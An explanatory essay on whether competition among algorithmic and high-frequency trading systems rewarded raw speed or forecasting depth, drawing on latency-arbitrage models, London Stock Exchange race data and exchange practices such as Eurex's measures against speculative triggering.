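# Algorithmic trading competition: did it select for speed or strategic depth?

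## Automated trading, and what it would mean to select for speed or depth

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial securities, choosing what to trade, when and at what price without a person approving each order. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) traces its rise to cheaper computing, better mathematical models of markets and an increasingly complex financial system. High-frequency trading (HFT) is its fastest branch. HFT firms trade with their own money, respond to events within millionths of a second, send very large numbers of small orders and hold positions briefly. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018) puts their share at around half of all trading in US shares and US futures (contracts that fix today the price of a later exchange), and around a tenth in foreign exchange for near-immediate delivery.

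Trading programs have competed for money since the 1980s, and the unprofitable ones tend to disappear. On one view, this competition favoured speed, because the program that reacted first won and anything that slowed it down was a disadvantage. On the other, it favoured programs that predict well, adjust to change and take account of their opponents. The two views are hard to compare because "depth" covers several properties, and a program can have one without the others. A program, the people who write it and the firm that pays them can also face different pressures.

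### How an electronic market matches orders

An exchange's limit order book is its list of standing offers to buy and sell. *Limit order books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. Each order commits a trader to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. If someone on the other side already offers that price, the trade happens at once. Otherwise the order stays in the book until another trader accepts it or the trader who placed it cancels it.

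The bid, b, is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, and the ask, a, is the lowest that any waiting seller will take. The gap between them, s = a − b, is the spread. The midpoint, (a + b)/2, is commonly used as "the price". Most exchanges use price-time priority, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) notes. Under this rule, orders at better prices trade first, and orders at the same price trade in order of arrival.

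*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka, 2010) gives an example from a real order book for Microsoft shares, recorded before Nasdaq confined prices to whole cents. The bid was $24.062 and the ask was $24.069. Suppose an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08.

| Place in the queue of sellers | Price | Shares on offer | Shares the new order buys |
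|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.069 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | $24.069 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | $24.070 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | $24.080 | 200 | 200 |

The buyer gets 1,700 shares at an average of about $24.0706. The next seller wants $24.09, which is above the buyer's limit, so the remaining 300 shares join the book as the new best bid at $24.08. If the order had been for only 500 shares, the earlier of the two sellers at the lowest price would have sold everything and the later one nothing. When sellers ask the same price, time of arrival decides who trades, even if nobody has any news.

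A market maker quotes one price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it. One who bought at $24.062 and sold at $24.069 would earn seven-tenths of a cent a share. Gould and colleagues explain that this gap compensates the market maker for the risk of holding unwanted stock and of trading with someone better informed. Public information can be enough to give another trader that advantage. If a public price has just moved and the market maker's quote has not, another trader can profit by trading at the old quote before the market maker withdraws it, a practice known as latency arbitrage.

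Traders who accept other people's quotes pay the spread instead of earning it. If they hold a position for a time h, the round trip costs at least half the spread at entry and half the spread at exit, or (s<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t+h</sub>)/2. They profit only if the price moves further than that, which it rarely does over very short periods. Kearns and colleagues simulated a trader who knew the future, accepted only existing quotes, and closed each position after a fixed time. Scaled up from 19 heavily traded stocks to all US shares in 2008, the trader's greatest possible profit was $21 billion at the longest holding period, ten seconds, and $21 million or less at the shortest, ten milliseconds. The calculation excludes market makers, but traders who pay the spread can earn little over very short periods, however good their forecasts.

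### From program trading to large models

Until the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange's order books were handwritten on printed forms, according to a Cato Institute review of MacKenzie's work. Instinet, which let institutional investors trade with each other electronically, dates from 1969. Program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a basket of stocks at once, arrived in the 1980s, as did the early statistical funds, of which Renaissance Technologies became the best known. In 1989 David Whitcomb, a finance professor, and James Hawkes, a statistician, started Automated Trading Desk (ATD) in Charleston, South Carolina. Bloomberg Businessweek's *How the Robots Lost* (2013) calls it the world's first high-frequency trading firm.

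Island, an electronic share-trading venue, opened in 1996. US exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents in April 2001, around the time Getco, Jump and Tradebot were extending high-frequency trading from futures to shares. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for trading across competing exchanges.

The speed race ran from about 2005 to 2015. Spread Networks opened its fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey in 2010, and high-frequency trading (HFT) firms had microwave links fully working on the route by 2011–12. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* reports that US regulators concluded HFT had not caused the crash but may have made it worse. In August 2012, a faulty program cost Knight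 Capital more than $400 million. The CFA Institute's *What Fintech Can Learn from Decline and Reinvention of High-Frequency Trading* (2017) reports that by 2017 many firms were telling the investment profession that speed was no longer enough and that they were turning to prediction.

In the latest phase, in 2025 and 2026, trading firms are spending on large models. Jane Street has bought $6 billion of computing from CoreWeave, and Hudson River Trading trains its models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*.

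### Five things that "depth" can mean

Depth in a trading system can mean several things. The system may perform many operations between an event and its response, or use a complex model with many inputs and parameters. It may adapt by changing its rule as the market changes. It may model its opponents, so that its output depends on an estimate of what other traders know or will do. Or it may have a long horizon, either looking far ahead or holding positions for a long time. People who argue about whether markets reward sophistication often switch between these meanings, which are very different in real systems.

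ATD's first model forecast the price of a share 30 seconds ahead, which is a long time in HFT. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016), which recounts the firm's history, describes a simple model that took a weighted sum of a handful of inputs. These included the size of the best bid relative to the best offer, the recent trend in transaction prices and, the most predictive, the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The weights were Whitcomb's informed guesses. He had designed the method with Hawkes to predict horse races.

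In 1952, Harry Markowitz published a portfolio rule that Kirilenko and Lo suggest may be the first algorithmic strategy. It uses the expected returns of a set of securities, and how those returns vary together, to determine how much of each to hold. The rule does not include other traders, and an investor can follow it for years.

A crude trading system can still depend heavily on what its opponents do. Early HFT algorithms used, as one signal, changes in the quotes of Nasdaq's official market makers, who might be altering their prices because they were working through a large investor's order. A program needs only a line or two of code to act on such a change, and the inference about the opponent is made by the programmer who writes that code.

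Adaptation and complexity are also separate properties. A running average that updates after every trade is always changing, though it consists of one number. A neural network with a billion fixed weights may be far more complex, but it does not change until its owners retrain it.

Some of these properties may have increased while others decreased, so it makes little sense to ask whether competition selected for depth in general. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that in the early 2000s a program could more or less check whether the bid was bigger than the offer, and that the same signal now needs much more nuanced treatment. He also said that a response time of five microseconds was adequate in 2011, but that by 2016 the simpler signals required less than one. If both recollections are right, models became more complex as the time available for each decision fell.

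### Work before the event and work after it

Those two trends are compatible because most of the work can be done offline, meaning in research and training before the event that the system responds to. Only the computation between the event and the response is online. ATD's staff chose the weights in their equation offline, and the system multiplied them by the latest prices online. In the extreme case, researchers work out the right response to every likely event in advance, and the live system only looks up the stored answer. Chips with circuits configured for a single task (FPGAs) can shorten the online step further.

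Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at Jane Street, says that some of the firm's strategies must respond to a packet of data in under 100 nanoseconds, roughly the time light takes to travel the length of a basketball court. The firm also spent $6 billion on computing, and Blockworks reports that Minsky sees much of the value of that purchase in "giving researchers faster iteration times". The largest models are too slow for the fastest trades and have to make their money over longer horizons, but faster experiments help researchers develop both fast and slow strategies.

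A short reaction time therefore limits how much a system can compute on the spot, but we can infer little from it about how much thought went into the system beforehand. A reaction time of 100 nanoseconds alone does not show that trading is a contest of simple machines.

### The algorithm, the research process and the firm

Selection here means that profitable things grow and unprofitable ones drop out, whether or not anybody intends the result. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who has studied markets as ecologies, describes how trading moves prices in the short run and how profits change the mix of strategies in the market over longer periods. Profits can act on an algorithm, the research process that produces algorithms, or the firm that owns both.

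ATD is a good case for keeping them apart, because MacKenzie had access to its founder and to his private letters to shareholders. Its algorithms changed constantly, but the research process that produced them lasted longer than any one of them. The original model made money on the New York Stock Exchange until the profits faded, and in 1994 the firm earned almost nothing. It then moved into Nasdaq shares with a technique its staff had learned from successful human traders. By the end of the 1990s it was running twenty trading algorithms, and the inputs to its forecasts eventually grew from a handful to about a hundred.

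ATD then came under pressure to trade faster. Decimal pricing cut the spread on heavily traded shares to one cent, which hurt ATD as a market maker, and faster competitors arrived. The firm lost $16 million in 2003. It set up a task force to reduce delays, and in the process removed risk controls from its software, which made the firm more fragile. Later a programmer swapped a plus sign for a minus sign, and the program repeatedly doubled its holdings instead of keeping them near zero. The firm lost $3 million in the 52 seconds before someone pressed the stop button.

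ATD survived by applying its forecasting to orders from retail investors, which it paid brokers to send, rather than by getting faster. A former employee told MacKenzie that the firm had hundreds of milliseconds, perhaps a full second, to respond to these orders. He also said this slower business was what Citigroup wanted when it bought ATD for $680 million in 2007. Slow algorithms were losing in the fast markets, but the firm lasted because its people could find another use for what they knew. One company's history cannot show how common that was, but it does show that competition may select for speed in algorithms without selecting for it in firms.

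### What evidence could settle the question

The cleanest evidence of selection for speed would come from two traders with equally good forecasts and different delays, if the faster one earned more and grew. Evidence of selection for depth would come from traders with equal delays and unequal forecasts, and it would have to specify which kind of depth differed. Competition could select for speed in some places and depth in others. Kearns and colleagues suggest that only a fast trader can capture a profit that appears almost immediately, while almost any competent electronic system can capture one that builds up over a longer period. If competition sorts systems by opportunity, fast systems should dominate the first kind of trade, and the better forecasters, including slow ones, should do well in the second.

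Rain and snow created a natural experiment in 2011 and 2012 by interrupting the microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey, which only some firms had at the time. Those firms lost their speed advantage, while everyone's forecasting models stayed the same. MacKenzie cites work by Shkilko and Sokolov which found that trading conditions for everyone else improved when the links failed. The effect disappeared once HFT firms in general could rent microwave capacity.

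That last detail is a reason to be careful with evidence from profits, because selection for speed can be most severe when no firm seems to profit from being fast. US market makers' revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016, according to figures from the consultancy Tabb Group, reproduced by the CFA Institute. Commentators at the time partly blamed unusually calm markets. Another possible explanation is that firms had matched each other's speed. If every firm has bought the same link, none of them earns extra from it, but any firm that gave it up would lose money. The London School of Economics' *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023) stresses that the private value lies in relative speed, while gains in absolute speed no longer improve markets.

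Secrecy makes all this harder to check. Researchers cannot tell from public data whether a person or an algorithm placed an order, and they have no list of high-frequency traders to sample from. MacKenzie interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them from high-frequency trading firms, and they did not usually disclose their methods in detail. When asked how some firms learned of trades before the exchange announced them, one replied that if he explained he would lose his job and "might lose my legs too". The size of the industry's profits is also uncertain. Kearns and colleagues collected estimates that included two from the same research group, which gave $21 billion or more in one report and $8.5 billion in another.

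Survivorship bias distorts the information that does become public. A researcher who finds interviewees at industry meetings and through introductions from earlier interviewees will mostly meet people whose firms lasted long enough to be known. Failed firms leave few records, so a method that ruined ten firms and enriched one can look successful. Simulated results are not a safe substitute for those records. The simulation that persuaded Whitcomb to trade on ATD's own account overstated its profits by 200 per cent.

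Gaps in the public record probably make trading look more like a pure race than it was. Outsiders can find evidence of speed, such as cables, rented towers and time stamps, but a better forecast leaves almost no trace, and its owner has every reason to keep it hidden.

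## Why a race for an outdated price rewards the first response

Latency arbitrage is the part of trading closest to a pure race, and economists have measured it in some detail. All participants try to reach the same outdated quote, and the exchange serves whoever arrives first.

### One race, step by step

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013; final version 2015) gives an example from 9 August 2011 involving two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. The E-mini is a future that trades in Chicago. SPY is an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose units trade like shares) that trades in the New York area. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a day, an hour or even a minute.

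At 1:51:39.590 p.m., the E-mini jumped by about 2.5 index points in Chicago, but SPY had not yet moved in New York. Light takes roughly four milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so nobody in New York could know of the jump any sooner than that. When the news arrived, SPY's market makers had a reason to replace their offers to sell at the old price with higher ones. Other traders had a reason to buy SPY at the old price and sell the E-mini at the new one, which traders call sniping.

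The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so the market maker is safe only if its cancellation arrives before every sniper's order. Otherwise, a sniper buys at the outdated price and the market maker has sold too cheaply. The odds favour the snipers because the market maker is one firm racing against many. If ten equally fast firms compete and one of them owns the quote, that firm cancels in time once in ten races.

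The market maker learns that its quote is wrong at the same moment as everyone else. Snipers can exploit the quote without a better forecast than the market maker's, by quickly carrying out a rule written long before the event, such as "if the E-mini rises by more than this much, buy SPY".

### The price of being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim model this race with N firms that have each bought the fastest technology, at a cost of c per hour. One firm, the market maker, quotes prices, and the other N − 1 wait to snipe. Investors trading for their own reasons arrive λ<sub>invest</sub> times an hour, and each pays the market maker half the spread, s/2. Public news arrives λ<sub>public</sub> times an hour. L is the average value, per piece of news, of an outdated quote to whoever snipes it. L falls as the spread widens, because a price move smaller than half the spread is not worth sniping.

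All N firms are equally fast, so the market maker escapes one race in N and each sniper wins one race in N. Their hourly profits are:

Market maker: λ<sub>invest</sub> · s/2 − λ<sub>public</sub> · L · (N − 1)/N − c

Each sniper: λ<sub>public</sub> · L/N − c

Firms can choose either role. If quoting paid better, snipers would start to quote and would undercut the existing spread. If sniping paid better, the market maker would stop quoting until the spread widened. The spread therefore settles where the two profits are equal. When we set them equal, c cancels out and the two fractions of L add up to one:

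λ<sub>invest</sub> · s/2 = λ<sub>public</sub> · L

So investors pay, through the spread, exactly what outdated quotes are worth to the racers. More firms will buy speed as long as a sniper's share of that prize exceeds the cost, and entry stops when:

λ<sub>public</sub> · L = N · c

Suppose the prize is $1,000 an hour and speed costs each firm $100 an hour. Ten firms enter, one as the market maker and nine as snipers. The market maker collects $1,000 from investors, loses $900 to the snipers and spends $100 on technology. The snipers win $100 each and spend it all on technology. None of the ten firms makes a profit, and the investors' $1,000 goes to the people who sell cables, chips and space on radio towers.

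If the technology cost half as much, twenty firms would enter and total spending would still be $1,000. Investors gain nothing from cheaper speed, because the equation that sets the spread does not include the cost of speed.

In the model, only relative speed matters. If all ten firms became a thousand times faster, each would still win one race in ten. The same would be true if they all agreed to buy no speed, and each would save $100 an hour. But any firm that broke the agreement would win every race. Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

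### Shorter opportunities with the same profit

If the model is right, competition should shorten these opportunities without making them less valuable. Budish and colleagues tested this on the E-mini and SPY using exchange data from 2005 to 2011.

The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. A trader whose system took 20 milliseconds to respond would have been in time for more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011. The number of opportunities varied widely from year to year with market volatility, because prices that move more often also go out of line more often.

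The 2013 version counts about a thousand opportunities a day for this one pair, worth roughly $75 million a year. It also shows that they are unlikely to run out, because SPY and the E-mini trade in separate order books and nothing makes the two books change at the same instant. In 2011 the correlation between their returns was about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond. Returns on pairs of similar companies, such as Home Depot and Lowe's, also became less correlated over shorter intervals. Over the years the prices took less and less time to adjust to each other, but over short enough intervals their movements were always unrelated.

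This is good evidence that the prize survived competition, at least for one of the most obvious trades, but weaker evidence of how much traders earned from races in general. The researchers found the opportunities in price records and calculated what they were worth to someone who captured them. Those records do not show who tried and failed, and it is hard to generalize from one pair of securities to a whole market.

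### Counting the losers in London

An exchange's order-book data record only events that change the book. The book doesn't change when a trader tries to snipe a quote that is already gone, or when a market maker tries to cancel a quote that someone has already hit. So ordinary market data leave out the losers of every race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got round this by using the messages themselves. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to failed attempts, and cover the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. A single clock recorded when each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, the point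 after which a trader can do nothing more to speed it up.

To count as a race, a cluster of messages had to involve at least two participants acting on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to succeed, at least one had to fail, and at least one had to be trying to trade, not just cancel. The messages also had to be so close together that nobody could have been reacting to the outcome of the first one. This time limit depended on how long the exchange took to process that message, and it averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never exceeded 500.

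| | 100 largest shares | Next 250 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Part of trading volume that took place in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |

For the largest shares, that is about one race a minute. If messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would fall within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day, so very few of the 537 races can be coincidences. These figures depend on how a race is defined. If a race must have at least three participants, there are 229 a day. If messages up to three milliseconds apart can belong to the same race, races make up 44% of trading volume in the largest shares.

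Aquilina and colleagues found that an average of 79 microseconds passed between the first successful message in a race and the first failed one. The median was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was between 5 and 10 microseconds. Races in a typical large share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but more than a fifth of the share's daily trading happened in that time. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the edge of the network first lost to a later one, because the computers that check incoming messages do not all take the same time.

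A few firms did most of the racing. In the 100 largest shares, the top three won 54% of races and the top six won 82%. The same six sent the first failed message in 85% of races. Almost every other firm was too slow to compete. The most successful firm won 21% of races and lost 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and lost 27%. We would expect these results if a handful of firms were roughly equal in speed and small differences decided who won.

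About 90% of races ended with a successful snipe and 10% with a successful cancellation. Four of the top six firms were mainly snipers and took five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two did a lot of both but provided more than they took. Participants outside the top six owned 58%, by value, of the quotes that traders hit in races, but won fewer than a fifth of the races.

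Slower firms kept quoting, and Aquilina and colleagues show that the model allows for this. A slow market maker loses every race, which costs it λ<sub>public</sub> · L per hour, but it does not pay c for speed. It earns the same amount from the spread, λ<sub>invest</sub> · s/2, so it breaks even. In the model, then, the race selects for speed among snipers without driving slow market makers out of business.

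The London data fit this reasonably well. After allowing for how the price moved over the next ten seconds, market makers outside the top six earned 0.15 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the value traded when there was no race, but lost 1.93 basis points in races. The top six lost almost as much when a sniper caught them, 1.70 basis points, even though they tried to cancel far more often. So speed seems to have helped firms more in attacking other firms' quotes than in defending their own.

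### From two pounds to $5 billion

The average race in the largest shares was worth about half a tick per share, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues calculated this by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint ten seconds later. They did not follow each firm's later trades, because many of those would have taken place on other exchanges. The median race was worth nothing by this measure, so the average of about £2 per race comes from a minority of races in which the price moved further.

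Races still carried a fairly low risk of loss. About 20% lost money when measured at up to one second afterwards, and 70% of those that made or lost anything made money. For comparison, the head of Virtu, a large HFT firm, has said that around 51 or 52% of its trades are profitable.

Across all 350 shares there were about 71,000 races a day, worth roughly £132,000 in total. That is 0.42 basis points of the value traded on the exchange, or £41,900 for every £1 billion. Race profits rose in proportion to trading volume, which alone accounted for 81% of their day-to-day variation. Adding volatility improved the fit slightly. Aquilina and colleagues used these relationships to estimate annual race profits of about £60 million for all trading in UK shares and about $5 billion for share trading worldwide.

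The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on whether messages must be within 50 microseconds or three milliseconds of each other to count as one race. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the central estimate is $7 billion. The 2020 calculation used volumes from 15 share markets, according to *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a summary of the study by the trading company Lime.

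The range accounts for uncertainty about what counts as a race, but not for the possibility that London is unusual. In the United States the same share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so one price change can leave many quotes outdated. In a country with a single exchange there may be fewer. The $5 billion also excludes futures, bonds, currencies and options, where similar races take place. It is probably safest to read the figure as an order of magnitude.

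The measurements are also more than ten years old. The figure for 2020 applies relationships from 2015 to a later year's trading, so it does not show whether the races have changed. No one seems to have published a count of races from later exchange messages, perhaps because researchers need a regulator's help to get the data. Markets Media's *Sharks in the Dark* describes a related measurement in dark pools, venues that do not display orders before they trade and usually copy their prices from a public exchange. At least 4% of trading there took place at outdated prices. Firms have become faster since 2015, so the gaps between winners and losers are probably shorter now, but it is not known whether races still account for a fifth of trading in large shares.

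### How much accuracy can make up for arriving late?

In the model, every firm reads the news equally well. Suppose instead that one trader is fast and crude and another is slow and accurate. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each trade gains or loses 1, and a trader who is beaten to the trade pays nothing.

| | Fast rule | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is right | 60% | 75% |
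| Average gain per trade | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |
| How often it arrives first | 90% | 10% |
| Earnings per opportunity if only the first can trade | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Earnings per opportunity if both have time to trade | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The fast rule earns more than three times as much as the better forecaster in the race, but less than half as much when the opportunity lasts long enough for both to act on it.

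To find the break-even point, let q be the chance that the slow model arrives first. It earns 0.50q per opportunity and the fast rule earns 0.20(1 − q). These are equal when:

q = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50) = 2/7, or about 29%

The slow model must therefore win at least two of every seven races to match its rival. More generally, the break-even value of q is the fast trader's average gain divided by the sum of both traders' average gains.

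Better forecasting alone cannot close the gap in this example. A model that was always right but arrived first only 10% of the time would earn 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the crude rule. It would have to arrive first in one race in six to match the crude rule's earnings.

Real traders meet a mixture of opportunities. If a fraction r of them last long enough for both the slow model and the fast rule to trade, the slow model earns 0.05 + 0.45r on average and the fast rule earns 0.18 + 0.02r. In this example, the slow but more accurate model earns more when r is above about 0.30.

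In the London data, half of all races had a gap of 46 microseconds or less between the first success and the first failure. A winner that had spent another 50 microseconds on a better forecast would have arrived behind the first loser in more than half of the races. An extra 200 microseconds would have put it behind in about nine out of ten, which is roughly the situation of the slow model in the table. These figures partly reflect the definition of a race, which excludes long gaps, but delay still greatly reduced the chance of winning these races.

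The assumption that losing costs nothing is nearly true in London, where an order that failed to trade at once and expired cost a penny, compared with an average prize of about £2. The example's assumption that arrival order is unrelated to the quality of the trade is more doubtful. An old quote may still be available to a slow trader because faster traders saw it and chose not to trade on it. If so, the trades the slow model wins would be worth less than its average forecast suggests, and it would need to win even more races to break even.

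### Do fast traders also make trading cheaper?

Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. One good argument for this is that a market maker who can update quotes quickly takes less risk in posting them, and so can offer a narrower spread. Computers also cost less than the people who used to do the job. If fast firms win business by quoting better prices, they are being rewarded partly for a useful service and not only for speed.

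The history supports part of this. Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading became clearly cheaper as markets went electronic, but they point out that most of the fall in cost came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, largely before the most intense years of the speed race. Budish, Cramton and Shim claim that spreads are wider than they need to be, because market makers have to recover what they lose to snipers. They do not claim that spreads are wider than they were before trading was computerized.

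Sniping may also make it harder to trade in large amounts. A sniper takes the whole of an outdated quote, so a market maker who doubles the size of a quote doubles the loss from sniping, but only some investors want to trade the larger quantity. Market makers therefore offer less at each price.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate how much investors would save if the races stopped, for instance because exchanges replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. They divide race profits, which equal 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, by the spread investors pay on those trades, which is a little over 3 basis points measured from the midpoint. The result is a saving of about 17% of the spread. That is roughly 50 pence for someone buying £10,000 of shares, but it matters much more to a pension fund that trades billions.

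The 17% comes from a formula, and nobody has observed it in a market without races. The model behind it assumes that competing market makers would pass the whole saving on to investors. The rainstorms that cut some firms' microwave links are more direct evidence that other traders gain when a speed advantage disappears, though only a few firms had that advantage.

Both sides can be right about different amounts of speed. Replacing a person with a computer that updates its quotes in milliseconds probably made trading much cheaper. A firm that beats its nearest rival by 5 microseconds collects the profit from the outdated price, but it is harder to see what investors gain, since the rival would have corrected the price almost as quickly.

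## What the fastest trading systems compute

When a few microseconds decide a race, a trading system has almost no time to compute anything before responding to an event. The fastest systems now start responding to a message before they have received all of it.

### Where the time went

An automated trade starts when an exchange sends out a packet of market data, a short message reporting a change in the order book. The packet travels to a trader's machine, which reads it, updates its record of the market, decides whether to trade and, if so, sends an order. The order travels back to the exchange and waits to be processed. Each of these stages used to take much longer.

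Exchanges' computers were an early bottleneck, as MacKenzie explains in *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down to Nearly the Speed of Light* (2026), an interview for the podcast Odd Lots. In the late 1990s, Instinet might take a couple of seconds to match a buyer with a seller, while Island took two milliseconds. At that speed, a trader's distance from the exchange began to matter. The owner of Tradebot realized that trading on Island from Kansas City put his firm at a disadvantage. By 2005, firms like his were moving their servers into Island's computer room, or into another firm's offices in the same building.

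Trading firms also cut the delay between cities. Getco joined stretches of existing cable to make what was then the fastest route between Chicago and New Jersey, known in the industry as the gold line. Spread Networks' cable was straighter. But the glass in a fibre-optic cable slows light to about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal that takes four milliseconds through the air takes at least six through fibre, however straight the cable, so microwave links were faster than any of the cables.

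Exchanges also got faster. Global Trading's *Transparency Through Latency Analysis* reports that Eurex, a large German futures and options exchange, cut its average round trip from about 3 milliseconds to about 250 microseconds with a new trading system. Firms moved their fastest decisions from software to chips called FPGAs, which Global Trading's *The need for speed* calls the industry standard for cutting response times from microseconds to tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The head of Exegy, which supplies such technology, says the top firms take nine nanoseconds, though it is unclear which steps this includes.

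| Change | When | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island's faster matching | Late 1990s | About 2 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Servers beside the exchange | By 2005 | At least 50 microseconds | About 2 microseconds |
| Straighter fibre, Chicago to New Jersey | 2010 | Depended on the route | At least 6 milliseconds |
| Microwave on the same route | 2011–12 | At least 6 milliseconds | Just over 4 milliseconds |
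| Eurex's new trading system | Around 2013 | About 3 milliseconds | About 250 microseconds |
| FPGAs in place of software | Standard by 2025 | Microseconds | Tens of nanoseconds |

The figures for servers beside the exchange are recent and come from *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) by Deutsche Börse, which owns Eurex. The paper compares the one-way delay inside the company's data centre with the delay on its slower outside networks. In the early 2000s, a trader in another city would have saved milliseconds by moving their servers into the exchange's data centre.

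MacKenzie remembers people talking about milliseconds when he began his research in about 2011, microseconds two or three years later and nanoseconds by about 2018 to 2020. Light travels roughly 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Stéphane Tyc, the head of McKay Brothers, which sells fast data links to trading firms, told Global Trading that an FPGA might save nanoseconds where a better link can save milliseconds. Firms have already made most of the millisecond savings, and exchanges no longer let them gain by sitting closer to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. Deutsche Börse, for example, keeps all its traders' cables within 35 centimetres of the same length, a difference of 1.75 nanoseconds. The remaining competition is over the speed of the firms' own machines.

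### What the machines look for

In share trading, most of the signals that MacKenzie's interviewees described come from a few sources. The futures market is the most important, because share prices in New Jersey tend to follow index futures in Chicago, as SPY followed the E-mini. A trader can also watch the same share on other exchanges, or related securities such as a competitor's shares. The order book also provides signals, because the price is more likely to rise when buyers at the best bid want far more shares than sellers are offering at the best ask.

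None of this takes much arithmetic. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, in *Nanosecond Microstructure*, estimate the fair price of a future from its order book like this:

P = m + (Δ/2) · (V<sub>bid</sub> − V<sub>ask</sub>)/(V<sub>bid</sub> + V<sub>ask</sub>)

Here m is the midpoint, Δ is the tick, and V<sub>bid</sub> and V<sub>ask</sub> are the quantities quoted at the best bid and best ask. Suppose the tick is 1, the best bid is 5,000 for 900 contracts and the best ask is 5,001 for 300. The midpoint is 5,000.5 and the fraction is 600/1,200, or 0.5, so the estimate is 5,000.75. The researchers use the formula to measure prices, not to describe any firm's strategy, but it formalizes the comparison between bid and ask that traders were making twenty years ago.

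Some of the best evidence of what the fastest traders want to know comes from Eurex. The exchange puts markers near the front of its data packets to show whether a trade has taken place and whether an order has widened or narrowed the spread. It later added one to show whether a trade was for more than one contract. Deutsche Börse recommends these markers to traders who need to make the fastest decisions. Each marker records a simple fact, already worked out by the exchange, about something that has just happened.

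### Responding before the message ends

Eurex introduced the markers because traders were responding to messages before they had finished reading them, a practice called speculative triggering. Deutsche Börse describes what a trader can learn from a packet as it arrives. The first bits show only that something is coming. The address that follows identifies the data stream, and the packet's stated length then indicates the type of message, such as a trade report or a single new order. The quantity and price can arrive as late as 100 nanoseconds after the first bit, which is enough time for a line carrying 10 billion bits a second to transmit 125 bytes.

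The fastest firms start sending an order when the first bits of a packet arrive, and read the rest while their own message is going out. They start early because the switches that carry orders into Eurex pass each message along before receiving all of it, so a message's place in the queue depends on when its first bytes arrive. A firm that waits to read the price may end up behind several others.

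Most packets turn out not to be worth trading on, so a firm that has already begun sending an order needs a way to back out. Traders were therefore sending Eurex large numbers of pointless messages to hold their places. Eurex's *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020) scheduled a remedy for July 2020. Eurex created a dummy address, and a firm that loses interest can redirect its message there while still sending it. The first switch then discards the message. The markers come early enough in the data packet that even a firm with a reaction time of zero can read them and still change the address.

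According to Deutsche Börse, far fewer messages reached its matching engines after the change. The later marker for single-contract trades also significantly reduced speculative reactions to those trades in several of the main futures. Traders had apparently been racing to respond to trades they would have ignored if they had known the size.

In Deutsche Börse's measurements from February 2025, the exchange's own network accounted for at least 2,787 nanoseconds between a data packet leaving the exchange's equipment and a response arriving. In the most active products, around ten participants had total times below 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines took less than 43 nanoseconds, which is less time than the price can take to arrive.

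Such tiny differences matter partly because a queue magnifies them. In a burst of activity, Eurex matches about 300 messages per millisecond, or one every 3.3 microseconds. If a market maker's cancellation arrives a few nanoseconds too late and ends up behind 20 other orders, it waits about 67 microseconds, during which any of those orders can trade against the market maker's quote.

### Mosaic Finance against Eurex

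Mosaic Finance, a high-frequency trading firm in Paris, says that some of its rivals broke the rules on Eurex, which limits each line to 30,000 Ethernet frames (complete network messages) per second. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports the allegation that rivals were sending millions of malformed fragments per second, which the limit did not catch because they were not complete frames. When real market data arrived, a firm could turn the fragment it was already sending into the beginning of an order. Celent, a research firm, compares this to keeping your hand on the buzzer in a game show without having to answer.

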